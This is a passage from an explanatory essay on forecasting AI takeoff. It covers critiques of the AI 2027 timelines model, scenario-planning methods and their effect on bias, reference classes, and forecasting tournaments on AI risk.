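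titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument behind it, and endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, never infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
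| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

The earliest dates were too early, since in August 2026 Lifland still expected even AC to be years away. The other curves are still hard to tell apart. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds a plateau plausible, but data from the rising part of an S-curve are very weak evidence of how high it will level off.

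When several curves fit, forecasters have to choose between them on other grounds. The project gives two arguments for superexponential growth. First, an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point growth has to become faster than exponential. Second, very long tasks depend mostly on planning and on noticing and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over from one task to another. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less improvement than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

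titotal doubted the second argument because AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. The first argument gives no date. Growth could stay close to exponential for many years before it bends. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a particular date. For that to happen, the time taken by each turn of the feedback loop has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. The paper also warns that time horizons could become infinite while other measures of intelligence did not.

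Lifland tested his own choice of curve in a way that other modellers could copy. He estimated how much easier later doublings should be before working out what values of α his estimates implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave about 7 percent, but comparing weeks with years gave about 30 percent. No constant α fits both. He kept a constant one in the rebuilt model, with a median of 8 percent, because he found no better curve that was equally simple. (That model measures each doubling by the increase in effective compute it needs, not in months.)

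On the podcast, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could put the infinite horizon in 2045 on equally good grounds. Lifland answered that this kind of dependence on intuition was unavoidable for now. That dependence limits the model more than any of the bugs did, because correcting the code can't fix it.

By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project had three ways of deciding what would count as an AC, including time horizons and coding uplift. All three gave similar dates, which the project took as a mildly encouraging sign of robustness. The agreement is only weak evidence because the same people built all three methods into the same model, so an error in the shared parts would shift all three dates together.

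### Checking against past data

A backcast runs a model into the past to see whether it reproduces what happened. titotal's backcast exposed the averaging error. It implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66 percent faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. It also implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without AI.

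Before the AI Futures Project corrected a bug in its model, the superexponential curve fitted past time horizons poorly. Afterwards it fitted them well, and the exponential curve missed the earliest points. The project admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because it hadn't run a backcast before publishing. If it had, it would have found the bug.

Lifland gives backcasts only limited weight. He expects doublings to become much easier once tasks take weeks or months, but in late 2025 the longest tasks in METR's set took people about 30 hours. A model's fit to these shorter tasks is therefore weak evidence for or against his view. His position is consistent, but it means that the data don't cover the most important part of the curve.

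The data are also less solid than they look on a graph. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement of how long a human takes, so it used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. An AI can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

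An AI that improves steadily will seem to speed up as it passes through that easy stretch of task lengths. GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes, was in that stretch. A modeller who adjusts α to match the apparent speed-up may be fitting a quirk of the tasks. Outside the stretch, Nguyen and Fithian found that each doubling of task length added roughly the same difficulty. They found no sign that longer tasks become easier to master within the range METR measured, though they don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

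### Feeding in absurd inputs

One reader tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. Nobody does any task in 15 billionths of a second, so the input is meaningless, but any sound model should give a much later date in response. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because about half of the runs used other curves, so someone who looked only at the most likely date would have missed the change.

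The result follows from the equation. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, all 36 take 44 months, and the horizon becomes infinite one month later. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes therefore delays Lifland's ten-year target by only eight months. The peak came even earlier in the simulation because many runs started with a shorter doubling time and all of them included AI's help with research.

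Mowshowitz agreed that the test had exposed a fault, and recommended playing with a model until it gives a stupid answer, then working out why. He thought the acceleration should begin only once AI can do tasks that take at least a few minutes, because automating shorter ones saves researchers little time.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily AI improves depends on how capable it already is. Under this rule, with α still at 0.1, an AI with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds takes 16 years to complete its first doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. The reply is reasonable for such an unrealistic input, and it means the test doesn't refute superexponential growth. But it also means that users can't safely change the starting horizon by itself, a restriction missing from the original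 write-up. Even with ordinary inputs, the forecast date still depended heavily on α, which was a guess.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with such weak support. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about when AI will transform legal work, even if they refuse to put a number on it. Mowshowitz similarly objected to judging the forecast by the standards of physics, since people have to make decisions before evidence of that quality exists. Another writer, who admired the critique, argued that AI forecasting will never be as rigorous as physics and that doing nothing is also a bet.

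In the discussion that followed, a critic said that a formal model can be worse than none. His example was an economics paper on government debt that people had used to argue for austerity in the 2010s. The paper became much less convincing after other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it.

The project is right that publishing a model has an advantage over keeping an intuition private. titotal could find a nine-month error only because the code was public. But only people who examine the model get that advantage. Most of the scenario's readers saw graphs and a reference to detailed research, and could not tell that one of the most influential numbers was a guess. The project has since added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". It could have added this at the start. Running a backcast and testing the model on a few strange inputs would also have taken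 very little time compared with the months it spent on the story.

### The acceleration since 2024

AI progress did speed up, but that may not vindicate the disputed curve. The most careful comparison of curves is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each of four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. It repeated this after adding one more result at a time to the data used for fitting. The main test was each curve's average error over the following six months. This test is harder to pass than a backcast because a curve gets no credit for matching the data used to fit it.

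Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's 50 percent time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth showed none. It was based on unusual machine-learning problems that AIs had to solve in five attempts without outside tools, and it had only about a year of results from before the change, so an acceleration might not have shown up. Epoch also cautions that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

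Across those three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch plotted the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means steady exponential growth. The trend is therefore best described as a single change to a faster steady rate, which resembles the third of titotal's six curves more than the second. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate precisely. None of its eight curves was exactly the one in the AI 2027 model, and six months is too short to distinguish curves that diverge years later.

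A made-up example shows how far an observed speed-up should move a forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance to the old trend continuing, 30 percent to a single change to a faster steady rate, and 30 percent to doublings that keep getting faster. The observed speed-up had a 10 percent chance of happening under the first possibility and an 80 percent chance under each of the others. The three probabilities become about 8, 46 and 46 percent. The old trend now looks unlikely, but continual acceleration is still no more likely than the single change, even though it has gained 16 points.

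The project read its own evidence in much the same way, saying in December 2025 that new results were mostly evidence of how fast horizons were doubling and gave little reason to think doublings would keep getting faster. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a stronger case that doublings are speeding up, because it addresses the mechanism as well as the trend. The post argues that on big software jobs with easily checked results, AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes, so each further doubling of the horizon is already easier than the last, but that on many other tasks AIs are still held back by poor judgement and mistakes they fail to notice. If it is right, the disputed curve may describe one kind of work long before it describes the rest of AI research.

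### What to report with a model

A modeller who publishes a takeoff forecast should include:

- the code and data, and the settings that produced each graph;
- a list of inputs, showing which come from measurements and which from judgement, with a range for each;
- how far the median, and the chance of arrival by an important date, move when each input goes from one end of its range to the other;
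- any input values that change the answer to "never" or make it infinite;
- which inputs have to change together;
- the result with each major component switched off;
- results for several kinds of curve, including one that levels off, with a probability for each and the reason for it;
- a backcast, a test on data left out of the fitting, and a statement of whether the modeller saw the results before choosing the curve;
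- what happened when someone entered absurd values, and why;
- a log of corrections, with the forecast before and after each one.

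## Writing several scenarios instead of one

A forecaster can get different futures from the same data by fitting several kinds of curve, and a scenario writer can likewise tell more than one story. Businesses and governments do this in scenario planning, where they write a few contrasting futures and prepare for each without trying to predict which will happen. Readers who see several stories may be less likely to mistake any one for a forecast. But each extra story also gives them another outcome to imagine, and imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely.

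### The oil crisis and the common method

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces the practice to American and French government agencies of the 1950s, which had to make policies with effects lasting decades. The oil company Shell took it up in the late 1960s. By the early 1970s, its planners had written scenarios ranging from oil-producing states restricting supply to growth continuing without a crisis. Shell's leaders had therefore already thought through a disruption when the 1973 embargo came, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026). The method became famous, and by 1981, 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it.

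Shell's success is weak evidence that scenarios work, because people rarely talk about the exercises that missed what happened. Paul Schoemaker, who wrote the most cited papers on scenario planning, has called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal".

Most versions of the method have the same steps:

1. Choose the decision that the scenarios should inform. A government institute might need to decide how many AI evaluators to hire before 2030.
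2. List the forces that could change the answer, such as chip supply, regulation and how good AI becomes at research.
3. Pick the forces that are both very uncertain and very consequential.
4. Build contrasting futures from the different ways those forces could go, and write a story for each.
5. Name early signs that would show which future is on its way.

Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a proposal by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-author Peter Scoblic to write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario and have forecasters answer them. If the answers start to match one cluster, that scenario is becoming more likely. The article's example scenarios include a pandemic that ends quickly and one that lasts for years and unravels globalisation.

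Scenario planners usually require only that a story could happen. They treat all the stories in a set as equally plausible and assign them no probabilities. This is reasonable for a company that wants to prepare for whatever happens, but a takeoff forecaster also has to say how likely each future is.

### Grids, trees and combinations

*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists 23 variations on the technique, in eight categories. Three approaches cover most of what a takeoff forecaster needs.

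The simplest method uses a grid with two axes. Workshop participants pick two uncertain forces, give each two possible values and write a story for each of the four boxes. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem, in which the oil cartel either holds together or splits and the Middle East is either at peace or at war. They develop only two of the boxes, an embargo during a war and growth after a peaceful split, because an analyst would find the other two less insightful. But one of the boxes they leave empty, a united cartel in a peaceful region, is the future that Shell's "surprise-free" scenario projected. A planner may be right to skip a dull future that everyone already expects, but a forecaster can't skip it because it may be the most probable one.

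A branching tree puts the uncertain events in order. All the scenarios start the same way and split when distinctive events happen, so each split is also an early sign of which scenario is unfolding. A scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. However, a mistake near the root affects every scenario that branches from that point.

Morphological analysis can handle more than two forces. The analyst lists the possible values of each force and considers every combination. This turns up futures that nobody would have thought of, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten forces with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, so somebody has to decide which ones to discard.

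### Do scenarios reduce bias?

Consultants recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, and Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) provided early support. In two of its four experiments, MBA students chose strategic issues, made best guesses about quantities such as profit margins or market share, and put a range around each guess. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker's explanation was that scenarios trigger the conjunction fallacy, which raises people's estimates for remote outcomes and so offsets their habit of giving ranges that are too narrow.

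The study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges anyway on a second attempt. In a note to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker also reports that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges, because they didn't believe the reasons they came up with.

Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago as far as five decades ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

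Phadnis and colleagues then studied experts making real decisions. They ran workshops for American transport agencies, at which company executives and government planners judged whether to invest in particular roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Within each type of organisation, the researchers randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios to work on in the morning. In the afternoon, the whole group compared all the scenarios.

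In the first study, experts changed 55 percent of 343 judgements by the end of the day, but their overall confidence did not change significantly. In the second, they changed 69 percent of 285 judgements, and average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. The researchers could not check whether the judgements had become more accurate, because it would take decades to see how the investments turned out.

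The experts' reactions to a single scenario are more relevant to narrative bias. After studying a scenario, they favoured an investment more if it was useful in that scenario and less if it was not. They had long experience of their subject, yet a few hours with one scenario about the next 30 years changed their views. Someone who reads only *AI 2027* before deciding what to do about AI faces much the same risk.

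The most worrying results come from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked political experts to imagine a range of futures for Canada, which might have broken up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent, as Econlib (2006) reports. An expert might picture Quebec seceding, then the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario while Alberta moved closer to the United States. Each story seemed credible while the expert was thinking about it, and the expert did not lower the other probabilities to compensate.

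The experts' accuracy also fell, because they had raised their probabilities for things that never happened. This drop depended somewhat on luck, since the same exercise might have improved their accuracy if Canada had broken up. The total of 158 percent would have been wrong in either case.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blogger's account of Tetlock's book, reports that considering scenarios hardly changed the hedgehogs' scores, because they dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory. The foxes' scores got worse, especially when they were forecasting in their own specialism. An AI researcher who takes other people's takeoff stories seriously may therefore need more protection against narrative bias than one who doesn't.

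Schoemaker's wider ranges and Tetlock's inflated totals could have the same cause. If stories make remote outcomes seem more likely, they will help someone whose range was too narrow and harm someone whose probabilities were about right. But the effect may be unreliable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) note in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they could not reproduce Schoemaker's finding, that Phadnis and colleagues could not either, and that researchers have tested few of the 23 approaches.

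### Making the probabilities add up

An expert whose probabilities total 158 percent could divide each by 1.58. This brings the total to 100 percent but can leave individual probabilities badly distorted, as in this made-up case.

| Future | Before writing stories | After writing stories | Divided by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 70% | 76% | 48% |
| Takeoff within a year | 20% | 44% | 28% |
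| Governments halt development | 10% | 38% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

After the exercise, the forecaster thought a gradual takeoff slightly more likely than before, yet its probability had dropped by 22 percentage points. The unlikely futures gained the most because their probabilities had more room to rise.

It is better to prevent the inflation by dividing 100 points among the futures before writing any stories. The forecaster should define the futures so that exactly one of them must happen, which usually means adding one for "anything else". If a story later makes its future seem more likely, the forecaster can add points to that future only by taking them from another and explaining why the other now deserves fewer. The stories should also be about equally detailed, as support theory implies.

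In 2011 the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence agencies, randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and warned them not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100 percent. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that people with scenario training forecast more accurately than people with no training, but less accurately than people trained in probability.

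*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) looked only at forecasters who had answered more than 30 questions. Errors were 11 percent lower with scenario training and 10 percent lower with probability training than with no training. The difference between the two kinds of training was negligible.

So people can consider many futures without losing accuracy, at least if they are also taught to keep their probabilities coherent. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from that rule, because the training covered several other things. The tournament's questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, while takeoff forecasts usually cover much longer periods.

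### Four ways a takeoff could go

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort disagreements about advanced AI into three groups: whether current approaches can produce it, how fast capabilities grow, and how fast AI spreads through the economy. The example below sets the first aside by assuming that the Automated Coder (AC) arrives before 2031, and uses the other two as the axes of a grid.

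For growth in capabilities, the forecaster asks about the returns to automated research. Returns are high if software efficiency, adjusted for any extra chips, doubles more times in the second year after AC than in the first, and low otherwise. Adoption is fast if AI does at least a fifth of American office work, measured in hours, two years after AC, and slow otherwise. The forecaster gives high returns a 40 percent chance. Fast adoption gets a 50 percent chance if returns are high and 30 percent if they are low, because the forecaster expects companies to buy more AI if it keeps improving.

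| Future | Returns to research | Adoption | Probability | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General boom | High | Fast | 20% | AI companies ration access because customers and their own researchers want the same chips |
| Takeoff in the laboratory | High | Slow | 20% | Companies keep their best models for their own research |
| Useful but steady | Low | Fast | 18% | Companies move chips from research to paying customers |
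| Long haul | Low | Slow | 42% | Companies cancel orders for data centres |

The four probabilities add up to 100 percent because every future in which AC arrives before 2031 belongs in exactly one row. The overall chance of fast adoption is 38 percent. Multiplying this by the 40 percent chance of high returns would give the general boom 15 percent, but the correct figure is 20 percent because the two factors are related.

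The forecaster can also use the grid to estimate the probability of an event defined clearly enough for a judge to decide whether it happened. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) within two years of AC is 70 percent in the general boom, 60 percent in the laboratory takeoff, 10 percent in the steady future and 5 percent in the long haul. Weighting each by the probability of its future gives 14 + 12 + 1.8 + 2.1, or about 30 percent. A reader who had seen only a story about the general boom might well have estimated 70 percent.

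The early signs all concern what companies do with their chips, which outsiders can partly observe. A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in one future than in the others. A record score on a coding test would not help, because all four futures begin with AI that is excellent at coding. Sarma and colleagues suggest two warning signs, AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and AI doing more than half of AI research. These would give a planner in 2026 reason to rethink scenarios with long timelines, but they would not help distinguish the four futures, because both will probably have happened by the time AC arrives. Even a good sign can mislead by itself, since companies might cancel data centres because of a recession, so it helps to write a cluster of questions for each future.

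### Nine questions and ten futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a much larger set between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and cut them to nine that seemed reasonably independent. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI makes the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding agreement to restrict it.

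Nine such questions have 512 combinations of answers. The staff discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. These fall into five clusters: a plateau, dominance by big AI companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a takeoff. Some scenarios share their opening years word for word until an event separates them.

Comments from a panel of 20 outside experts improved CFG's arms race scenario. In the first draft, the race always led to acute conflict between America and China. In response to the comments, CFG added an ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without open war. A single team could easily have missed this ending, because war is a more natural end to a story about an arms race.

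The method has drawbacks for anyone who wants probabilities. Two of CFG's rules exclude scenarios without automated research if they include either an arms race or unsolved alignment (the problem of making AI share its developer's goals). Together, these rules cut the combinations without automated research from 256 to 64, but leave all 256 combinations with it. CFG had sensible reasons, including that alignment matters less if AI stays weak. But a reader who took the number of surviving combinations as a guide to likelihood would think automated research far more probable than anyone had argued.

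CFG also left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted them because misuse matters more to policymakers, and it says they are not unlikely. Because the scenarios don't cover every possible future, their probabilities should add up to less than 100 percent.

CFG also left the speed of takeoff out of its final nine questions. It had considered asking whether a company would go from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, but decided that the speed would mostly affect the risk of misalignment. Anyone using the set to forecast takeoff would have to add that question back.

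CFG considered assigning likelihoods but chose not to, so that policymakers would consider each future on its merits. But policymakers have to weigh the scenarios somehow, and without numbers they may well give most weight to the one they remember best. CFG did estimate how fast the largest training runs would grow in each cluster, starting at 2.5-fold a year in the plateau and 3.5-fold in the takeoff. After one year, the largest runs in the takeoff would be only 1.4 times the size of those in the plateau, which is too small a difference to reliably tell which future is coming.

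### AI as an ordinary technology

The best-known rival to the takeoff stories is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because new methods have to be turned into useful products and people and organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

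Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits best in the long haul, the most likely of the four futures in the grid above. It would still be at a disadvantage beside *AI 2027*, because it is an argument and has no characters, dates or crises. For a fair comparison, someone would have to write out the 2030s as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them, with particular hospitals and law firms taking years to reorganise.

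The two accounts differ less than their titles suggest. In a joint article published in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached strong artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to match people at everything. They also agreed that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Forecasters can work on the remaining question of whether and when AI will become that capable.

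### When two stories count as one

Scenario planners hold that the stories in a set should differ in structure rather than vary one base case, which rules out many apparent alternatives. The two endings of *AI 2027* fail this test because both depend on the same account of how AI comes to automate research. A reader who asks which ending is more likely has already accepted everything up to the point where they split. If the shared account has a 20 percent chance of being right, the two endings have at most a 20 percent chance between them.

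Separate projects can also overlap more than they seem to. CFG's panel included Kokotajlo and Lifland of the *AI 2027* team, as well as Davidson. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper bound for its own. If CFG's takeoff scenario resembles *AI 2027*, the resemblance is only weak evidence for either.

Abdelwahed and colleagues have tried to get a computer to check whether scenarios differ. In October 2026 they described a program for this, Polyscene. An analyst lists the actors, the possible events, and what each event requires and changes. The analyst also sets rules that no story may break, such as that a divided cartel can't keep up an embargo, and chooses the drivers, which are the outcomes that distinguish one future from another. Polyscene then looks for every combination of these outcomes that some sequence of events can reach within a set number of steps,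 and produces one scenario for each combination. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones.

The researchers tested Polyscene on relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could be at war or not, which allows 32,768 combinations. With at most five events per story, Polyscene's stories reached eight of these combinations. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one of the eight, including all three pairs that did go to war by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time.

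That is an easy standard to meet, however, because the starting data already showed which countries were on bad terms. The researchers also published their rules after the wars had begun, so they may have been influenced by knowing about the wars. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

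Polyscene's results depend on the drivers that the analyst chooses. The two endings of *AI 2027* count as different scenarios if one driver is who controls AI in 2030, but they may well count as one if the only drivers are the returns to automated research and the speed of adoption. A takeoff forecaster should therefore choose drivers that fit the question before counting the futures in a set. Eight scenarios from Polyscene would not each have a one-in-eight chance, so the forecaster would still have to divide the 100 points among them.

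## Collecting and combining judgements from people who disagree

A forecaster who divides 100 points among several futures is still relying on their own sense of what is plausible, which a single story may have shaped. Other people's estimates can correct this only if they were formed independently. The estimates of twenty colleagues who have all read *AI 2027* and discussed it with each other may be no more informative than one person's.

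### Whom to ask, and when

People should write down their estimates before they discuss a question, because they tend to shift towards the first number they hear. They can then exchange reasons, argue and revise. An organiser who keeps the estimates from before and after the discussion can see how far people disagreed at first and how much the discussion changed their minds.

The group should include people from outside AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues suggest econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who may question assumptions that AI forecasters share.

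Outsiders have recently underestimated AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. An economist may therefore add more to a forecast of how fast AI will spread than to one of when it will automate research.

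### Starting from reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one being forecast. The forecaster takes the base rate, meaning how often the event happened in those cases, as a starting estimate and only then adjusts for what is special about the present case. A forecaster who reasons from a story starts with the special details and may never consider the base rate.

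Takeoff forecasters have used past technologies, such as electricity, and past accelerations in economic growth as reference classes. Sudden change is rare or absent in both. But an event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that happened s times in n cases as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/(n + 2) when s is zero.

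Suppose a forecaster lists 20 technologies that transformed the economy, none of which made its own development ten times faster within a year. Laplace's rule of succession then gives AI a 1/22 chance of doing so, or 4.5 percent. A sceptic who lists 200 important inventions, also with no such case, gets 1/202, or 0.5 percent. Suppose both agree that AI's growing role in research is four times as likely in a world heading for such a speed-up as in one that isn't. They multiply their odds by four and reach 16 percent and 2 percent. Their forecasts still differ eightfold because they disagree about which inventions belong on the list.

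### Four months of persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could close gaps like this. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They made and discussed their forecasts in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared estimates.

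*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

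Nobody can yet grade a forecast about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. But the tournament also included short-run questions, and by 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

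| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. But both were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Adjusting every forecast on the assumption that technology moves faster than people think would have improved the AI forecasts but made the hydrogen ones worse.

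Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did worse than both simple rules tested, predicting no change and extending the current trend, and even the median of everyone's forecasts did not beat extending the trend. This supports starting from a base rate or a trend. But such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't happen, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Extending a trend would also miss a takeoff that broke it.

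The institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. The experts' better results on AI tests are therefore little reason to prefer their estimate of 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

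The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's went from 25 to 20 percent, although many participants did not credit the arguments for their change of mind. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. (The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and many of the worried experts came through the project's funder, so it isn't the gap between typical experts and superforecasters.)

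The worried group and the sceptics both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their dispute was therefore about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which is also where takeoff forecasts differ.

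The groups had started from different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned from a world that usually changes slowly, while the worried participants reasoned from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as the spread of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents. Neither class fits AI well. The record of slow change comes from a period of human control, so it can't include a case in which something else took control. The comparison with mammals is weak because people build AI systems, test them and decide when to release them, and the mammals had no such influence over humans.

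The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which are exposed to the conjunction fallacy. One reader of the results thought they had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a poor guide. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. If both are right, a forecaster shouldn't rely on theoretical arguments or history alone, but can give each a weight and publish the weights.

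*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't disagree once their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The theorem doesn't show that a stalemate between people who start from different reference classes is irrational, because their priors differ.

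Adversarial collaboration has also had mixed results in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had tried the method reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported that they hadn't, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Even when nobody changes sides, a collaboration can show whether people disagree about facts, theories or values. Sarma and colleagues consider this more useful to decision-makers than a consensus.

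### What the expert panel expects

The institute now surveys a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who regularly answer new questions about AI, as do superforecasters and members of the public.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the experts' figures, the overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40 percent (half of 80 percent), and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

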